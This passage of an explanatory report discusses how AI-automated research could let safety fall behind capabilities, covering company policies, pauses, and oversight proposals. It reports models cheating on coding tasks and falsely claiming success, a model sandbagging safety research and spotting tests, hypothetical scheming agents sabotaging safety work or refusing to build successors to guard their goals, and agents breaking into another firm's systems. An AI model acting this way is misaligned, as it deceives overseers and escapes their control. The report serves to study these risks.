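A company can also make mistakes when it combines evidence from several papers. Suppose its AI agents write ten papers, each concluding that the next model is safe and each with a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if every paper depends on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a one in ten chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is also one in ten. A company that overlooked this shared assumption would be far too confident that the model was safe, even if the uncertainty stated in each paper was correct.

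Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect them to be harder to catch in research done by AI. Training rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Some will be unlike any mistake a human colleague would make, such as an agent naming a file "scheming_test" and so revealing the test to the model being tested. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, and the volume and difficulty of their work would make it even harder to oversee.

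Nobody has yet measured whether AI research contains more hidden errors than human research after people have reviewed it, so this part of the case rests on plausible reasoning, with some support from the behavior of current models. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes models that oversell their work and leave out problems, mostly on tasks that are large or hard for a program to check, where reviewers most need an honest account.

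Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. The first is to train agents on similar tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, but this is hard to confirm on a task nobody can grade. The second is to break a difficult judgement into easier pieces, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Existing ways of dividing up a judgement don't deal well with evidence that shares hidden assumptions. The April study is relevant to the first remedy. Anthropic suggests that if the study's methods for learning from a weak teacher worked widely, developers could use them to train agents on work that people judge poorly. The failure to improve Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that this is still some way off.

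### Can people trust an automated safety researcher?

A scheming AI system would make the problem worse. It might have a reason to sabotage safety research, because success would let people discover and change its goals. It could deliberately do worse work than it could have done, which researchers call sandbagging, or produce work that looked good but had a serious flaw. It might have no reason to sabotage capabilities research, which would make its successors more powerful. A company could then see its automated researchers doing excellent work on capabilities and apparently good work on safety, and not realise that safety was falling behind.

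There are some early warning signs. According to frmsaul, OpenAI has disclosed that it caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks. This doesn't establish that Astra had a long-term goal to protect, as a model could hold back for other reasons. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor, and in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But Transformer reports that Astra often recognises when someone is testing it and writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did. Both make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence that Astra behaves well elsewhere.

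Carlsmith offers three replies to the trust problem. The simplest is that the first AI systems able to do expert alignment research may not be schemers. In 2025 he thought existing models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and research on a narrow question doesn't obviously require an AI with long-term goals. This reply is plausible for systems that resemble today's, but less reassuring if companies start training models on long real-world projects, because Hubinger fears that kind of training will produce long-term goals.

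Another reply is that researchers may be able to detect scheming and train it away. They can study models deliberately given faults, examine the inner workings of models, and get help from weaker AI systems they already trust. But they could stop looking too early if a model hid its goals well.

The last is that people can get useful work even from an AI they don't trust, as long as they can check the results and prevent it from doing harm. If an agent claims that its method catches 90% of planted faults, the company can plant new ones and count how many the method catches. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would use it only for long enough to produce AI that people can trust. The approach works best for measurable problems. It helps little with a long argument that a future system will be safe, because the checker may have no better way to find a hidden flaw than to read carefully.

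Checking finished work doesn't reveal sandbagging either, because people can't see the better work the AI chose not to do. frmsaul proposes a large benchmark for safety research, partly to expose any model that is strong at everything else but strangely weak at safety research. That would be useful, but a model that recognised the benchmark could do its best there and hold back on real projects.

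### Would AI systems refuse to build their successors?

Some people expect the difficulty of alignment to be enough to slow an intelligence explosion. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* argues that an AI with a goal of its own would face the same alignment problem that people do. A smarter version of the AI might have a different goal and work against the original AI. If the AI couldn't rule this out, it would have good reason not to build the smarter version. Capabilities research would then pause until the AI systems doing it had solved alignment.

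This argument applies only to AI that has lasting goals, understands the danger and is able to refuse. Today's models help build their successors every day, and Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on a model more capable than itself. If a future model did refuse, its developer could train it to cooperate or use a different model. An AI that expected its developer to replace it anyway might also prefer to build the successor itself, hoping to pass on at least some of its goals.

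frmsaul (2026), in *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, finds the argument appealing but doubts that AI would find alignment as hard as people do. People are comfortable only within a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can operate across a much wider one, and the same may be true of values. A future that lacked just one thing people care about could seem terrible to them. An AI with simpler goals might be satisfied with a successor that only roughly shared them, and go ahead.

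An AI could also solve the alignment problem for itself without solving it for people. It needs a successor that shares its goals, whatever they are. If those goals differ from what people want, the successor would be more capable and have the same fault. The pause would last only as long as the AI needed to protect its own interests.

A refusal would be more valuable from an AI that did share people's goals. It might warn its developers that it couldn't make the next model safe, and they would have good reason to listen. But they would first have to align that AI, and then be willing to stop when it told them to.

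## What could keep safety from falling behind?

People can keep safety from falling behind by slowing capabilities research or by putting more effort into safety research. Bostrom's idea of differential technological development includes both. Other proposals would let governments and independent experts see what is happening inside AI companies, because outsiders can't respond to an acceleration they don't know about. Companies have tried some version of all three approaches, mostly on terms they set themselves.

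### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Some AI companies commit to taking precautions when their models reach a certain level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast for reasons that probably involve automation.

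In Anthropic's example of the doubling, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Progress has doubled when one year brings two years' growth, or about 81-fold. The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, and not just hiring or extra chips, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the increase. Further acceleration must also look likely if the trend continues.

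The size of the speed-up matters more here than how much of it AI caused. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, and Tadepalli puts the figure at 44%. Either share would probably count as substantial. But if the true speed-up was only 1.4 times, as METR found when it included other developers' models, Anthropic was still some way short of a doubling.

Meeting the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down. Its plan is to:

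- log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems;
- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- study its models' behaviour and inner workings, and try to fool its own auditing methods;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
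- publish reports on all this, with a review by at least one independent expert.

Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, though it does not promise to meet that standard alone. It says every frontier developer should make a strong argument that its models would not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including a state-backed team or the developer's own chief executive, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. AI systems might be doing much of the safety analysis by the time developers make this argument, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the AI has tampered with the evidence.

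Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. The company had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It has promised to aim for the industry standard when it can be confident its rivals are doing the same.

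This argument has some force, because a company a few months ahead would lose its lead within a few months of stopping. But the policy is then weakest when rivals refuse to slow down, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. In early November, Cotra concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had now crossed it.

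Anthropic's account changed within about two weeks, in successive drafts of the prospectus for its share sale. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened once and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

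A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

Counting expected progress is sensible because a benchmark score is available only after the research behind it has finished. A company that waited for several scores to confirm a faster trend could be a generation of models late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment. Zinner adds that Anthropic has not said which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

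Anthropic told investors that it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied and would publish more. It updated its policy page on 2 December but kept the July version of the policy in force (Anthropic, 2026).

### OpenAI's pauses

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company paused reinforcement learning on models it intended to release while it made their training environments more secure, according to Turing Post. Axios reported in August 2026 that this would take two weeks.

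OpenAI stopped again after a research model gained limited access to the internet, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

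These decisions slowed OpenAI down, so they are better evidence than any written policy that a frontier company will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But the pauses were short, and each dealt with a specific fault in how OpenAI contained its models. Closing a gap in safety research could take far longer. In the earlier example, where AI made capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast, the safeguards arrived about eight months after the danger. An eight-month pause would be more than twenty times as long as OpenAI's in September.

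Shelving a model also does less than pausing its training, since the company can still use the model for its own research.

### Slowing the whole industry

Brinsa recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down because he worried that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anthropic's research arm had argued in June that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing, according to *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* in Tom's Hardware. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubt that any one company can slow down without help from regulators.

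In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly argued that a long, global and well-enforced pause that also covered some kinds of computer hardware could reduce the risk much further than company policies could. He considered such a pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger.

Anthropic has a strong commercial reason not to slow down before its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. He concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

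Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or requiring good monitoring before a company expands its automated research. They also want governments to work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs. This would let a government halt a company's automated researchers without shutting down its customer chatbot.

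Slowing down would delay medical cures and the other benefits of advanced AI. How much this matters depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve. If an intelligence explosion would deliver ten years of progress in one year, capping progress at twice today's pace would stretch that to five years, still half the time it would take now. A complete stop would delay the benefits much more. Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence suggest that people now alive would lose a good deal from a long stop that barely reduced the risk.

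A harder problem is that rivals might continue in secret. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend preparing tools to verify that companies and countries keep to any agreement. Verification could be especially difficult for automated research, because a chip running a research agent may look much like one answering a customer's question. But data centres big enough for frontier research are hard to hide, so inspectors would at least know where to look.

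Governments could also abuse the power to stop AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the example of a government that slows down every company except its favourite. Governments could reduce this danger by writing the criteria for stopping research in advance and applying them to every company above a set level of capability. Leaving companies alone has a similar danger, since an unchecked intelligence explosion could give one company or state an enormous advantage over everyone else.

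### Reserving effort for safety

A company can also help safety research keep up by giving it more resources. While safety research is small, this can speed it up a great deal while slowing capabilities research only a little. Suppose a company spends 95% of its research budget on capabilities and 5% on safety, then switches to 80% and 20%. Safety research gets four times as much, while capabilities research loses only about 16%. Even if research speeds up only with the square root of its budget, safety research would go twice as fast and capabilities research about 8% slower.

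The best-known commitment of this kind is OpenAI's promise of compute to its Superalignment team. People familiar with the team said OpenAI never kept it. The promise covered a fixed amount of compute rather than a lasting share, and outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

A stronger promise would be to reserve for safety work a share of each month's research compute, including the compute that runs AI agents, and to let an auditor see the compute records. This would take more openness than Anthropic showed when it dropped METR's check of how it divides its compute.

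Companies might also meet a safety research target by relabelling work they already planned, such as training models to follow instructions. An auditor could count only projects whose main purpose is to find or prevent harm, though many projects would still be borderline.

If competition stops companies from reserving enough for safety research, governments could pay for more. Chan, Winter and colleagues list tax incentives, allocations of compute, prizes and advance market commitments as options. In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to pay for something that doesn't exist yet. For example, a government could promise to buy a monitoring system that catches 99% of the faults inspectors plant in AI-written code. The government would pay only if the system succeeded, so someone must be able to measure success. Similarly, extra compute lets automated researchers run more safety experiments,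 but does less for the conceptual work that people can't easily check.

### What outsiders need to know

Chan, Winter and colleagues propose three priorities for governments: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, working out how to direct and limit any intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. These preparations include defences against biological attacks and emergency plans in case people lose control of an AI system.

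Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of computing's Turing Award, co-wrote the paper with others including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Their involvement doesn't commit their employers to anything, but it makes the proposals harder to dismiss as coming from people who don't know how AI companies work.

To find out how far automation has gone, governments need something to measure. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a set of indicators and recommended that companies start tracking them:

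| Question | What a company could track |
|---|---|
| Does AI speed up safety research as much as capabilities research? | AI's test results on both kinds of research, staff surveys, and trials that compare people with AI |
| Can people still oversee the work? | AI's part in important decisions, what AI agents have permission to do, attempts by AI to get round controls, and errors that reviewers missed |
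| How much of the research has AI taken over? | Number of researchers, how they spend their time, the division of compute, and the share of spending that goes to equipment instead of people |

The indicators are most useful together. A company might reasonably let AI make more of its important decisions if the AI's work has few faults. But if AI is making more of these decisions while the number of faults is also rising, the company has a serious problem.

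The most relevant question for judging whether safety research is falling behind is how much AI speeds it up compared with capabilities research. A company could begin to answer this by surveying its staff. Researchers tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them, but comparing teams could still be informative. Suppose capabilities researchers report that AI makes them six times as fast, and safety researchers report three times. If both groups exaggerate by a factor of two, the true figures are 3 and 1.5, and capabilities researchers still get twice as much help. The comparison fails if one group exaggerates more than the other.

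Companies may object that the figures would help their competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions, and it is partly about safety, since speeding up other developers could make an explosion harder to control. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive indicators to governments in confidence, and that governments might collect them as industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets, but a total could hide one company accelerating much faster than the rest.

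A technical primer that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 describes steps developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public keep track. AISI says that the more of the research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next, so the share of research done by AI matters for safety even when the pace of progress is steady. In October, AISI wrote that it wanted to work with developers on shared standards, not impose requirements on them. Companies may be more open with an institute that can't punish them, but they can also ignore it.

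### Inspectors inside the companies

Figures that companies report about themselves are more useful if someone independent can check them. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model, but found that the report did not contain enough evidence to support it. Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

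Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before a company uses a new model internally, or placing inspectors inside some companies. They compare this to the American agencies that supervise nuclear power stations and banks.

Anthropic has started a voluntary version. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

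An inspector who sees everything may still be unable to tell the public much, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information METR couldn't share. A permanent inspector could see a trend change within weeks, while a subpoena could reveal what one company knew on one date. An inspector would be most useful to a government if they had to report to it and the company could not redact their findings.

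### Four minimum safeguards

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposes four precautions for companies whose AI agents do or greatly speed up much of their AI development:

1. People at the company should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its AI systems, even after automating that work.
2. The company should be able to detect internal agents that badly misuse its computing power, for instance by starting a training run without permission.
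3. It should quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from automated research.
4. It should have security good enough to stop insiders and outsiders from stealing critical AI software and using it to start an explosion of their own.

None of these measures would directly slow research, so companies could accept them more easily than a pause. The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for detecting misuse, since OpenAI's agents used OpenAI's computers to break into another company's.

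The requirement to understand how AI systems are built could become the most demanding safeguard. If agents write far more changes than staff can carefully review, the company has to find a reliable way to check the rest, let the agents do less, or stop claiming that it understands the work. A company that took the requirement seriously might have to slow down.

### What the law requires

California comes closest to regulating AI that companies use only internally. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. New York adopted its own law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

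The European Union's AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI.

Chan, Winter and colleagues think the existing reporting rules are inadequate. Some don't properly cover the use of AI for research inside companies, and others don't specify which indicators companies must report. A company could therefore double its pace of research without having to give a regulator the figures. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, but it did so in a document for investors that a company needs only if it is selling shares to the public.

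New laws might also arrive too late. In the worked example by Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI research becomes more than ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. A government that started work on a law on the day of full automation and took two years to pass it would finish about seven months after that speedup. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.
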